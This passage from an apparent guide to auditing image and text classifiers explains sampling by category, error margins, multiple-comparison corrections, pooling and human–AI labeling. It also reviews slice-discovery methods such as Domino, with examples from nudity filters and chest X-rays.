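The list should also have a category for everything else, filled by random selection. For example, library filters blocked a fly-fishing outfitter's site for no apparent reason, and none of the three sources would probably have led an auditor to test fly-fishing sites.

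The auditor should then finalize the list of categories and write down what belongs in each before running the classifier. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, distinguish confirmatory tests, which check hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns but can't settle whether they are real. They think most well-known tests of this kind are best understood as exploratory. An auditor can still explore, but a category added after the auditor notices several errors in it will look worse than it is.

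A category can also stand in for something else. If every dessert picture in the test comes from one cookbook shot with flash, a high error rate could be due to the flash. Barocas and colleagues mention a US government test of face recognition in which the programs more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. The testers' own report noted that the time between the two photographs differed between groups and might explain the gap. They describe three ways to deal with such factors:

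- Use the natural mix, with whatever lighting real dessert pictures have. This is cheap and gives a realistic rate but says little about causes.
- Hold the factor constant, for example by using daylight pictures only. This makes the comparison between categories cleaner but hides any problem that appears only with flash.
- Vary the factor deliberately, with enough daylight and flash pictures in every category. This is the most informative design and the most expensive.

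For a buyer who only wants to know what will happen to its own pictures, the natural mix is usually enough.

### Sampling each category separately

A random draw usually contains too few pictures from a rare category to measure its error rate well. If desserts make up 0.5% of the harmless pictures, a draw as large as Forsyth and Fleck's 4,289 controls will contain about 21 desserts. Getting 456 would take about 91,000 pictures. The auditor should instead decide how many pictures each category needs and draw that many at random from that category.

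The auditor can still calculate the overall rate afterwards by multiplying each category's rate by its real share and adding up the results. In this example, the filter has the same category rates as before, but the shares now come from a large photo service, and the auditor has sampled 500 harmless pictures from each category.

| Category | Share of harmless uploads | Sampled | Flagged | Rate | Share × rate |
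|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 60% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.60% |
| Portraits | 30% | 500 | 15 | 3% | 0.90% |
| Beach and pool | 9% | 500 | 60 | 12% | 1.08% |
| Desserts | 1% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | 2,000 | 180 | | 2.78% |

Dividing 180 flags by 2,000 pictures gives 9%, which is about three times too high for this service. The correct figure is the weighted one, 2.8%. Its margin of error is about 0.74 percentage points, almost the same as the 0.72 for a simple random sample of 2,000, which would have contained only about 20 desserts.

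To sample from a category, the auditor first has to find pictures that belong to it. The auditor can collect likely desserts using tags, album names or a program that sorts pictures by subject. People then confirm that each sampled picture shows a dessert and is harmless. This pool will miss some desserts, perhaps the least typical ones, so people can also check the sorting by looking for desserts in the sample from the category for everything else.

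False positives and false negatives need separate samples, because testing a classifier on 500 harmless beach pictures doesn't measure how often it misses nudes. Barocas and colleagues add that the two errors often hurt different people. When a face recognition system controls a workplace door, a false match harms the employer, while a missed match harms the employee who is locked out.

The sample for false negatives is usually harder to collect. If one upload in a thousand is a nude, finding 456 nudes takes about 456,000 random uploads. The auditor can't use only the pictures that the filter flagged, because those exclude the ones it missed. Dobi and colleagues address a similar problem by drawing a daily sample in which a picture's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score from an existing safety model. Every picture has at least a small chance of selection.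 They then weight each picture by the inverse of that chance, so one with a 1-in-10 chance counts as 10 and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000. This removes the bias towards suspicious pictures, and the same daily sample can be broken down by characteristics such as country and age of the content.

Unequal weights make estimates less precise. Dobi and colleagues track this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A sample of 100 pictures with a weight of 1 and one picture with a weight of 100 has an effective size of only about four, because that one picture supplies half of the total weight.

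### How many items a category needs

For a simple random sample, the number of items needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

| Expected rate | Margin (percentage points) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | about 1,520 |
| 5% | 2 | about 456 |
| 20% | 5 | about 246 |
| 50% | 10 | about 96 |

The sample size needed for a category hardly depends on the category's size, unless the sample is a large share of it. A service with a million dessert pictures needs to test about as many as one with 20,000.

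Comparing two categories is harder than measuring one. With 456 harmless pictures in each, a tester has roughly an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true rates are 5% and 10%, but only about a 25% chance if they are 5% and 7%. A test of this size that finds no significant difference therefore does not rule out a gap that could matter to a large service.

When a classifier makes no errors on n items, the upper 95% limit on its true error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% has a 99% chance of getting each item right, so its chance of getting 300 items right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. No errors in 300 items is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. A single error raises the limit to about 1.6%. Auditors who expect no errors should allow for the possibility of some, since even a filter with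 a true rate of 0.3% has only about a 40% chance of getting all 300 items right.

### Pictures that come in batches

These formulas assume that each item is a separate draw. Test items often come in batches, such as 20 pictures by one photographer or 30 pages from one website, and a classifier that gets one of them wrong is likely to get others wrong too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

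design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of items per batch and r is the correlation between the results for two items in the same batch. If r is 0, the items count as independent, and if r is 1, every item in a batch has the same result, so the batch counts as one item. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items.

When the program falsely flagged a picture in Forsyth and Fleck's albums, the chance that it also flagged another from the same album was roughly 15%, compared with 4.2% overall. These figures imply a realistic value for r of about 0.11. With 20 pictures per album, the design effect is about 3.1. A tester who wants the precision of 456 independent pictures would need about 1,400 in batches of 20, but only about 510 in pairs. It is nearly always better to spread the sample across many photographers, with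 a few pictures from each.

The correction can change how to interpret a test with no errors. Epoch AI's test of the text detector Pangram produced no false positives on 495 passages, five from each of 99 writers. If the passages were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be 0.6%. If Pangram always gave a writer's five passages the same verdict, the test would amount to 99 independent items, and the limit would be 3%. The correct limit is somewhere between the two, but this test can't narrow it down because r has to be estimated from errors.

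Batches can also produce false findings. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed a test of five commercial speech recognition systems that used 4,282 recordings of only 105 speakers. Counting each recording separately, they found strong evidence that race and gender interacted, meaning that the error rates of the four groups differed from the sum of a race effect and a gender effect. When they first averaged the error rates across each speaker's recordings, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, though the separate effects of race and gender remained.

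### Error margins for the 1999 albums

Forsyth and Fleck's program flagged 12 of 20 dessert pictures. The textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly for samples this small. If none of an album's 20 pictures are flagged, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 20 pictures can't prove that the program never flags that subject.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the true rate in question. For an observed rate p in n items, and with z = 1.96, its limits are:

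(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Flagged, of 20 | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (Desserts) | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 8 (Caverns, for example) | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 5 (Fabulous fruit, for example) | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 3 (Fungi, for example) | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

Even the low end of the interval for desserts is nine times the overall error rate of 4.2%. The ranking of the albums is much less certain because the intervals for desserts and caverns overlap heavily. The intervals would be wider for dessert or cavern photographs from outside these discs.

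### Eighty-three albums at once

A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so a tester who calculates 83 of them should expect about four misses. Similarly, if every album had a true rate of 4.2%, about 4 of the 83 would still get three or more flags in 20 by chance. Since 19 did, most of those must be worse than average, but the count doesn't show which ones.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of categories. An album then counts as worse than average only if a result at least as bad would occur by chance less than 0.06% of the time. Meeting that threshold takes at least six flags in 20, and five albums do: desserts, caverns, the Colorado plateau, cuisine, and barbecue and salads.

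The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the share of false alarms among the categories that the tester singles out, rather than trying to avoid any false alarm. For each album, the tester calculates the probability of a result at least that bad if the true rate were 4.2%, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. To keep false alarms to at most about 10% of the albums singled out, on average, the tester compares the first probability with 1/83 of 10%, the second with 2/83 of 10% and so on, finds the last one that falls below its comparison value, and singles out every album up to that point. This selects the ten albums with four or more flags. It leaves out the nine with three flags, because the probability for each is 5% and the nineteenth comparison value is 2.3%.

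Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend this procedure for flagging groups with high error rates. They recommend a stricter standard for declaring groups safe because, they argue, a false reassurance does more harm than a false alarm. They proved that, with large samples, the procedure's guarantee holds for categories that don't overlap, and for overlapping ones if each result is scored only as right or wrong. They tested it on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, looking for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average. An earlier analysis had found a high rate among African-American defendants. Cherian and Candès traced it to those under 25, and the procedure also flagged nearly every other group of under-25s.

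One method for declaring groups safe sets error-rate limits that hold for all categories simultaneously. The tester resamples the test data with replacement many times. In each round, the tester records the largest gap between the resampled and original error rates in any category, after adjusting for category size. The gap that 95% of the rounds stay below sets the margin for every category. Because resampling preserves any overlap between categories, the limits are less conservative than those from a Bonferroni correction. The method needs a reasonable amount of data. In simulations, limits that should have held 90% of the time held 82–84% of the time with 100 items and 88–91% with 1,600.

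The 1999 test was far too small to show that any album was safe. For a single album with no flags in 20 pictures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the flag rate is 14%. A Bonferroni correction for all 83 albums raises it to 31%. With 300 unflagged pictures per album, the corrected limit would be 2.4%, so a test can cover many categories as long as each has enough pictures.

### Pulling small samples towards the average

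An album that tops a list of 83 probably owes some of its position to luck. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each measured rate towards the average, and it moves small samples further than large ones. A simple version adds imaginary pictures to each album. With ten of them, flagged at the overall rate of 4.2%, the estimate is:

(flags + 10 × 4.2%) / (20 + 10)

For desserts this gives 12.42/30, or about 41% instead of 60%. An album at 15% falls to about 11%, and one with no flags rises to 1.4%. If the test had used 2,000 dessert pictures, the ten imaginary ones would have made almost no difference.

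The choice of ten imaginary pictures reflects how strongly the tester believes that albums resemble each other, and the tester can use the data to help choose this number. In the beta-binomial, the usual model for such counts, a correlation of 0.11 within albums corresponds to about eight imaginary pictures, so ten is reasonable here.

The target matters as much as the strength of the pull towards it. There was good reason to expect the program to do worse on food than on aircraft, so the average over all albums, 4.2%, is an odd target for desserts. The five food albums on Forsyth and Fleck's list had 35 flags in 100 pictures. Pulling desserts towards 35% instead gives an estimate of about 52%, which is probably a little high because any food albums with few flags would be missing from the list.

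Kawano and colleagues adjusted small-sample estimates by pulling them towards a target value, and found that most of the benefit came from choosing a good target. They estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on 34 types of task from about 27 graded questions per type, then checked the estimates against its results on all 9,324 questions. Pulling every type's estimate towards a common average barely helped. The typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points when they also used how hard the questions had been for earlier models and which of five larger groups each task type belonged to. A filter's auditor could do something similar with results from the previous version of the filter.

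Herlihy and colleagues use regression to find the targets. They treat each group's measured rate as a noisy observation and model it using traits that groups share, plus a separate adjustment for each group. A penalty keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. For photographs, the estimate for "desserts taken with flash" would draw on all desserts and all flash pictures, and would differ from what those imply only if the pictures in that group gave clear evidence for it. With no penalty the method returns the raw rates, and with a very large one it returns the same average for every group.

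Herlihy and colleagues tested the regression on hospital records, with patients divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. In a test set of 5,000 patients, eight groups had fewer than ten members, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. The regression's estimates were much closer to the truth than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower without being less reliable. Two simpler pooling methods produced estimates that were about as good. None of the traits made a detectable difference to false negative rates. The researchers took this as a sign that the sample was too small, and warned against treating it as proof that all groups had the same rate.

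Pooled estimates can mislead when a category really is exceptional, because pooling assumes that extreme results are partly luck. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) cautions that estimates from Bayesian models, which include the imaginary-pictures method, may be more accurate than raw rates but don't support the same statistical analysis as a confidence interval. It seems best to use pooled rates to rank categories and decide where to look next, and raw counts with their intervals to decide whether a category is safe.

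### Getting more from each human label

It costs little to run a classifier on another 10,000 pictures, but much more to have people decide which are harmless. Several recent methods therefore combine a few human judgements with many cheap ones from an AI model.

The basic method is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose an AI model reviews 10,000 dessert pictures and marks the filter's decision as wrong on 8% of them. People then check a random 300 of these pictures. The AI model had marked 9% of the 300 as errors, but the people find errors in only 6%. The AI model overstated the error rate by 3 percentage points on the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 pictures is 8% − 3% = 5%. The human checks correct the AI model's bias, and using all 10,000 pictures reduces the effect of chance in which 300 were drawn.

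A poor AI model can make the estimates less accurate. In tests by Kawano and colleagues, the basic method with a weak model had a typical error of about 10.5 points, compared with 8.2 for human labels alone. A version that first estimates how far to trust the model did no worse than the human labels.

The auditor can also concentrate human checks where they are most useful. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out that survey statisticians solved this problem in 1934 with Neyman allocation, which assigns more checks to the categories where the AI model's errors vary most. The paper also recommends checking whether those errors differ systematically between subgroups. A test by category needs this step, since a correction calculated over all pictures could be wrong for desserts. The savings from targeting may be modest. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), targeting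 reduced the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%, and only when the AI model was much more reliable in one category than in the other.

Other studies report larger gains. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a method that also uses unlabelled items. On hospital data, it reduced the error of performance estimates for patient subgroups by a factor of 2.4 for age, 2.6 for race and 5.3 for sex. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the items into groups and, within each group, prefer to label those the classifier probably got wrong. For a program that reads handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as accurate as 900 random ones would, though on everyday pictures the gain was only about 60%. They were estimating the overall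 error rate, so an auditor shouldn't assume the same gain for each category.

### Thresholds, labels and repeat tests

The auditor should run the test at the operator's threshold, because the ratio between two categories' error rates can change a great deal with the threshold. Mitchell and colleagues suggest publishing results with a slider that shows readers the rates at any threshold. The auditor should also submit test pictures through the same upload page or app that other users use, since resizing and compression may affect the scores.

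Wrong labels can make a filter's false positive rate look higher than it is. Suppose reviewers labeled 1,000 beach pictures harmless, but ten show nudity. A filter that catches 80% of nudes will correctly flag about eight of the ten, and the test will count all eight as mistakes. If the filter also makes five real mistakes, its measured false positive rate is 1.3% instead of 0.5%. This rarely happens with landscapes, because they contain hardly any nudity for reviewers to miss, so the beach category would look worse than landscapes even if the filter handled both equally well. Barocas and colleagues call a test's results meaningless if nobody can identify the extent and nature of the errors in its labels.

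To guard against this, the auditor can have two or three people independently label a random part of every category and compare how often they agree. Rechecking only the apparent mistakes biases the result, because it can remove errors from the count but never add any. Dobi and colleagues use an AI model to label their daily samples and test it against majority votes of three human reviewers. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest makes about half of the reported violations false.

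A category that seems to have a high error rate in the first round needs a second test on new items. If an album like "Images of Egypt" had three flags in 20, for example, the auditor could collect 100 new harmless photographs of Egypt from different photographers and decide in advance that ten or more flags will confirm the problem. The test will produce at least ten flags about 94% of the time if the true rate is 15%, but only about 1% of the time if it is 4.2%. When new material is unavailable, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the test data at the start, using one part to look for suspicious groups and the other to test them.

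All of these results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Mitchell and colleagues compare the first and fifth versions of the Perspective comment filter. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed, and the fifth performed much more evenly. An update can also introduce a problem.

Testing both versions on the same items makes changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 23 of 456 harmless food pictures and the new one wrongly flags 35. If each version were tested on a separate sample, a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. If both were tested on the same pictures, the auditor might find that 21 were wrongly flagged only by the new version and 9 only by the old one. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Some of the pictures should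 stay secret, or the developer may train the next version on them.

### When to stop dividing

A test by category always leaves some categories out, because any category can be divided further. Desserts, for example, can be divided into custards and fruit tarts, and fruit tarts into those photographed by daylight and those photographed by flash. The test therefore can't rule out a high error rate in a category it didn't include.

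Finer categories also make each category's error rate harder to measure precisely. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions behind 135,634 votes on a website where people compare chatbots' answers, trying between 100 and 600 groups. More groups gave more specific descriptions, but each group held fewer votes, and the chance that two chatbots' results were too close to separate rose almost in a straight line. They chose 400 as a compromise. An auditor with 4,560 harmless pictures faces the same trade-off. If the pictures are spread over ten categories, the auditor can measure a 5% error rate in each to within 2 points, but with a hundred categories the margin grows to about 6 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good category from one with twice the average error rate.

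Content can be divided into endless categories, which is a good reason not to claim that a classifier is safe on all content. Testing ten categories that matter is still useful, since a school that learns its filter flags 12% of beach pictures can act on that without knowing the error rates for other categories. A category is worth dividing if each part has enough items for a useful sample, and if either the operator would treat the parts differently or the classifier's features give a reason to expect different error rates. Automated searches can suggest categories that nobody thought of, and the auditor can add the plausible ones to the next round and test them on new items.

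## Finding failing categories that nobody has labelled

A test by category can find weaknesses only in the categories on its list. Forsyth and Fleck could report a rate for desserts because the photo library had already put desserts on a separate disc. Nobody had labelled the collapsed lungs without chest drains, and a radiologist noticed them only while reading through a model's mistakes. Slice discovery automates part of this search. A program groups similar items that a classifier often gets wrong, and then a person or another program works out what each group has in common. OODSelect looked for items that better models get wrong more often than worse ones do, whereas the programs below look for groups of items that a single classifier often gets wrong.

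### How Domino works

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that researchers still build on and compare their own methods with. The program needs test items, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions, but no access to the classifier's inner workings.

1. Domino turns each item into a vector, a list of numbers, so that items with similar content get similar numbers. For everyday photographs it uses CLIP, the model behind two of the audited image filters, which also turns phrases into vectors of the same kind.
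2. It divides the items into clusters that are alike in content, correct label and prediction.
3. It looks for the phrase whose vector best fits each cluster.

A classifier trained to recognise birds from photographs in which most birds appear against the sky might report birds in pictures of empty sky. Those pictures have similar vectors, the correct label "no bird" and the prediction "bird". Ideally, Domino groups them into one cluster and describes it as "sky".

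The second step uses a mixture model. It assumes that every item comes from one of a fixed number of clusters, each with a typical vector and its own shares of labels and predictions. Domino adjusts the clusters until they make the data as probable as possible. For each item, it adds up this product over all clusters:

cluster's share of items × P(vector) × P(label)^γ × P(prediction)^γ

The three probabilities are those within the cluster. The exponent γ controls how much the errors affect the grouping. When γ is zero, Domino groups pictures by content alone, and when it is very high, Domino may group all false positives together regardless of what they show.

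To describe a cluster, Domino averages its vectors, subtracts the average vector of the cluster's most common class, and picks the closest match from a list of thousands of phrases. Without the subtraction, Domino would probably describe a cluster of unusual birds as just "bird".

### What the benchmarks counted as success

To test Domino on weak categories they already knew about, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from everyday photographs, faces, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, they made a category rare in the training data, gave it many wrong labels or tied it to a shortcut. Some cases used simulated predictions instead of a real classifier's, so that there would be no other weak category to find.

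The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of a cluster's ten best-fitting items that belong to the known weak category. A search succeeded if at least one cluster scored above a set threshold. Domino found 36% of the weak categories, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, it ranked the category's exact name or a synonym first in 35–41% of tests, depending on the kind of weakness.

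These results are from 2022, and newer programs do better. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports a method that beat Domino on 886 public tests of the same type. But the measure makes these programs look better than they would in real use, because it scores whichever cluster best matches the known answer, while a real user has to look through all the clusters without knowing the answer. It also ignores everything after the tenth item. In *CB-SLICE* (2026), Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran Domino on a standard network for Waterbirds, the pictures of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. About half of the ten best-fitting pictures belonged to the weak group, but only 5% of the whole cluster did.

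### What people guessed from the clusters

A cluster is useful only if somebody can draw a correct conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then ran Domino and a similar program, PlaneSpot, on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they drew random groups from the photographs in which the model had missed the object.

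Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the student guessed what kind of photograph the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that fitted the guess, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted the guess as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that object in general. They found at least 15 such photographs for 136 of the 180 guesses.

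| Source of the group | Guesses that proved correct | Photographs that fitted the guess, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the guesses were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the photographs used to check the guesses came from the same pool that the programs had searched, so some of the errors that led to a guess may also have been counted as evidence for it.

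### A cluster of errors and a failing category

Johnson and colleagues found that descriptions fitting nearly every photograph in the cluster were no more reliable than descriptions in general. Among descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from those programs.

For example, suppose a nudity filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless photographs overall, and 20 of 400 harmless dog photographs, which is also 5%. A program that groups pictures by content and error could put those 20 photographs in one cluster. Anyone who looked at the cluster would see that every picture shows a dog and was wrongly flagged. But the description "the filter does badly on dogs" would be false, because the cluster leaves out the 380 dog photographs that the filter handled correctly. To test the description, somebody has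 to collect dog photographs without regard to whether the filter flagged them.

The students also disagreed about what the clusters showed. Three of them described each cluster, and for the clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three gave the same description, apart from wording, only 25% of the time and three different descriptions 30% of the time. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents a search method based on descriptive tags, notes that such groups have no ground truth because people can label the same pictures in very different ways. Disagreement can be helpful if the auditor tests each description as a separate guess.

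### Language models that propose categories

Several newer methods use text to find failing categories. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared the average vector of the images a classifier got right with that of the images it got wrong. It retrieved the 100 or 200 captions or radiology report sentences that best matched the difference, then used the language model GPT-4o to suggest features the classifier might depend on. For a classifier of collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, the same shortcut that the radiologist had found by hand. The method then compared error rates on images with and without each suggested feature. *LADDER* reports a 50% improvement in precision-at-10 over older methods on medical images, for about $28 in language model fees.

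*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used a language model to write descriptions of possible failures in object detection, partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the test images. A second model scored how well each detected or missed object fitted each description. The program kept a description only if errors became more common as the fit improved. It kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which errors followed no consistent trend.

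To test the method, three experts defined 21 types of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to a similar set for another task. The program's 102 descriptions covered 90% of the known types, and 74% of the descriptions matched one. *HiBug2*'s tag-based method returned 3,666 combinations of tags, which covered 71% of the types, but only 36% of the combinations matched one. A person could read 102 descriptions in an afternoon, but could not test 3,666 combinations. Real data would be harder for both methods, because the team had removed all errors outside the chosen types. The results also depend on a language model's judgment of what counted as a match.

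Benchmark scores for the same method vary widely between papers. In the Apple group's comparison, Domino had a perfect precision-at-10 on Waterbirds and beat LADDER there. It scored only 0.24–0.27 on a harder set of everyday pictures, where LADDER did better. Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53–0.72 for Domino on Waterbirds, probably in part because mismatched backgrounds were as rare in the data they searched as in the training data.

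Their own method, CB-SLICE, works with classifiers that first predict named features, such as a bird's size, and then use them to choose a label. It groups mistakes by the features the classifier got wrong, and scored 0.78–1.00 on four benchmarks. It also explained the Waterbirds errors more exactly. The classifier got about 80% of land birds on water right, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes. In one cluster, the classifier had wrongly predicted "medium size", a feature that belonged to water birds in 94% of cases. The method needs labels for all the features, which most test collections lack.

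Automatically generated category names can be badly wrong. When Konforti and colleagues gave Domino's naming step a cluster of women's faces, it produced "man". *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) warns that models may give plausible but incorrect explanations, and that different methods can divide the same failures differently.

### Names taken from medical reports

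Hospitals already have radiologists' reports on their X-rays and records of how each image was taken. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, added both to a Domino-style search. They trained classifiers with three planted weaknesses: a shortcut based on medical devices, a shortage of X-rays taken from the side, and wrong labels on X-rays taken from the front. The table gives the average precision-at-10. The baseline, which uses no clustering, is the share of all misclassified X-rays that had the planted feature.

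| Information used | Shortcut | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all errors | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and image records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image records only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Reports and image records | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The image records list the view, so they were excellent for finding the rare view. They were the worst source for finding the wrong labels, and more than half of the runs that used only records produced no valid cluster. Clustering by image content was no better than the baseline at finding the wrong labels, even though Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five clusters in each run.

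The program named each cluster with words that were more common in reports on the cluster's misclassified X-rays than in reports on correctly classified ones. It found "tube" and "line" for the devices, "lateral" for the side view, and "portable" for the X-rays taken from the front. The last label makes sense only to readers who know that portable machines usually take that view.

### Discovered groups in a large X-ray collection

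In most of these tests, the researchers knew in advance which group was weak. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a simplified version of Domino to medical images whose weak groups were not known beforehand. This version clusters images by content and prediction but not by correct label, so it can assign new patients to groups before anyone knows the diagnosis. A hospital could then check how accurate the classifier had been on earlier images in the same group and send patients in weak groups to a specialist. On chest X-rays, the method found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. On photographs of skin, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which accuracy was 5%.

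The team later examined the X-rays more closely. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used 223,228 images and a classifier for enlarged hearts. They found 15 groups, with accuracies from 61% to 92%. Groups based on recorded facts, such as age, sex and other illnesses, ranged from 80% to 94%. Some of the results, converted to error rates:

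| Group | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 6% | 53% |
| Black patients (from records) | 11% | 40% |
| A0: mostly men with a high body mass index | 5% | 90% |
| A6: no description found | 4% | 78% |
| A10: pacemakers, X-ray beam from back to front | 24% | 23% |
| A5: positive predictions | 98% | 2% |

Part of this spread comes from the method, because the program used the classifier's predictions to form the groups. Any group that consists only of flagged images has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of 0%, however good the classifier is. Group A5 consists almost entirely of flagged images, so its accuracy of 61% is roughly the classifier's precision on those images. The skin group's 5% accuracy looks like the same effect. A0 is more informative because doctors can check its description without running the classifier.

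To validate the groups, Bissoto and colleagues formed them on one tenth of the images and measured their error rates on another tenth. This guards against groups that stand out by chance, but not against the effect of using predictions. After a Bonferroni correction, 7 groups had a false negative rate significantly different from that of all other images, and 10 had a significantly different false positive rate. They also compared the recorded facts about each group with those about the rest of the images to see what its members shared. In a further test, they added two artificial marks to a copy of the data, and the search separated all four combinations of marks.

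The groups depend on which model produces the vectors. With a different model, the search found similar gaps in performance but different groups, four of which were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. The team also retrained the classifier to do better on A10, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on patients with and without the condition) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. Only 200 test images had been checked for pacemakers, so that gain could be due to chance.

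### Luck, missing names and missing data

As with the 83 albums, a search that tries many groups will find some with high error rates by luck. If a classifier errs on 5% of items regardless of content, and a program examines 3,666 groups of 50 items each, about 12 of those groups will have an error rate of 16% or more.

Some clusters have no usable description. The team described seven of the 15 X-ray clusters as at least partly "unknown". Two clusters described as support devices plus something unknown differed by 24 percentage points in their false negative rates, and nobody could say why. An auditor can still measure the error rate of such a cluster by having the program sort a new random sample into the clusters, but can't tell users which pictures to watch for.

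A search of the test data can't find a failure that the data don't contain. If a collection of 1,000 photographs includes five desserts and the filter flags three, the search has almost nothing to group. Language models can help by suggesting categories from general knowledge. In the Apple group's test, descriptions from general knowledge alone had a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for descriptions drawn from the images and 0.73 for both together. Someone then has to collect examples of any suggested category that is missing from the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give a false sense of security when they find nothing.

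### Cheaper ways to get ideas

Reading a random sample of errors takes an hour and requires no software. In Johnson and colleagues' study, it produced correct guesses 35% of the time, about half of Domino's rate. It works better with a sample of correctly handled items for comparison. In Forsyth and Fleck's test, we would expect about six of 30 random false positives to come from the five food albums on their list, compared with fewer than one of 30 harmless pictures that the program did not flag.

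Sorting errors by source is often better still, because the auditor knows the source of every item and can calculate error rates instead of just counting errors. Sources can be albums, websites, cameras or upload dates. An even simpler method only sorts results into true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, it beat Domino's clustering when the weakness came from a shortcut, presumably because most errors of one type then had the same cause.

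Complaints can reveal failures that are missing from the test data, but they come in one at a time, and people rarely complain about errors they can't see, such as nudes the classifier missed. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to reduce the work of grouping errors. A program selects the comments it classifies with the least confidence, and a person labels whether each one belongs to a given group. In one case, 250 labels out of a possible 12,504 were enough to recognise members of the group with 86% accuracy. Groups defined by a subject, such as comments about Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad".

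### From a suspicion to an error rate

The invented school district could combine these methods. It has 10,000 harmless photographs that people have checked, and its filter wrongly flags 5% of them.

1. **Search one half.** The district splits the photographs at random, keeping each photographer's pictures together, and searches only the first half. It sorts errors by source, reads a sample and then runs a clustering program. One cluster of false positives seems to show sand.
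2. **Name the category.** Several people describe the cluster separately. They suggest "deserts", "sandcastles" and "close-ups of sand", and write down what would count as each. Tools such as the one that Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, built for object detectors let users type in a description and see the error rate on matching images. The district looks especially for sand pictures that the filter handled correctly. It finds 40 close-ups of sand in the first half, 14 of them flagged (35%), while the other two descriptions fit few errors.
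3. **Check the other half.** People who can't see the filter's decisions pick out every close-up of sand in the second half. The filter flagged 4 of 38, or 11%. This is much lower than 35%, but too few pictures to settle the matter.
4. **Collect new examples.** The district gathers 300 harmless close-ups of sand from many photographers, without running the filter on them first.
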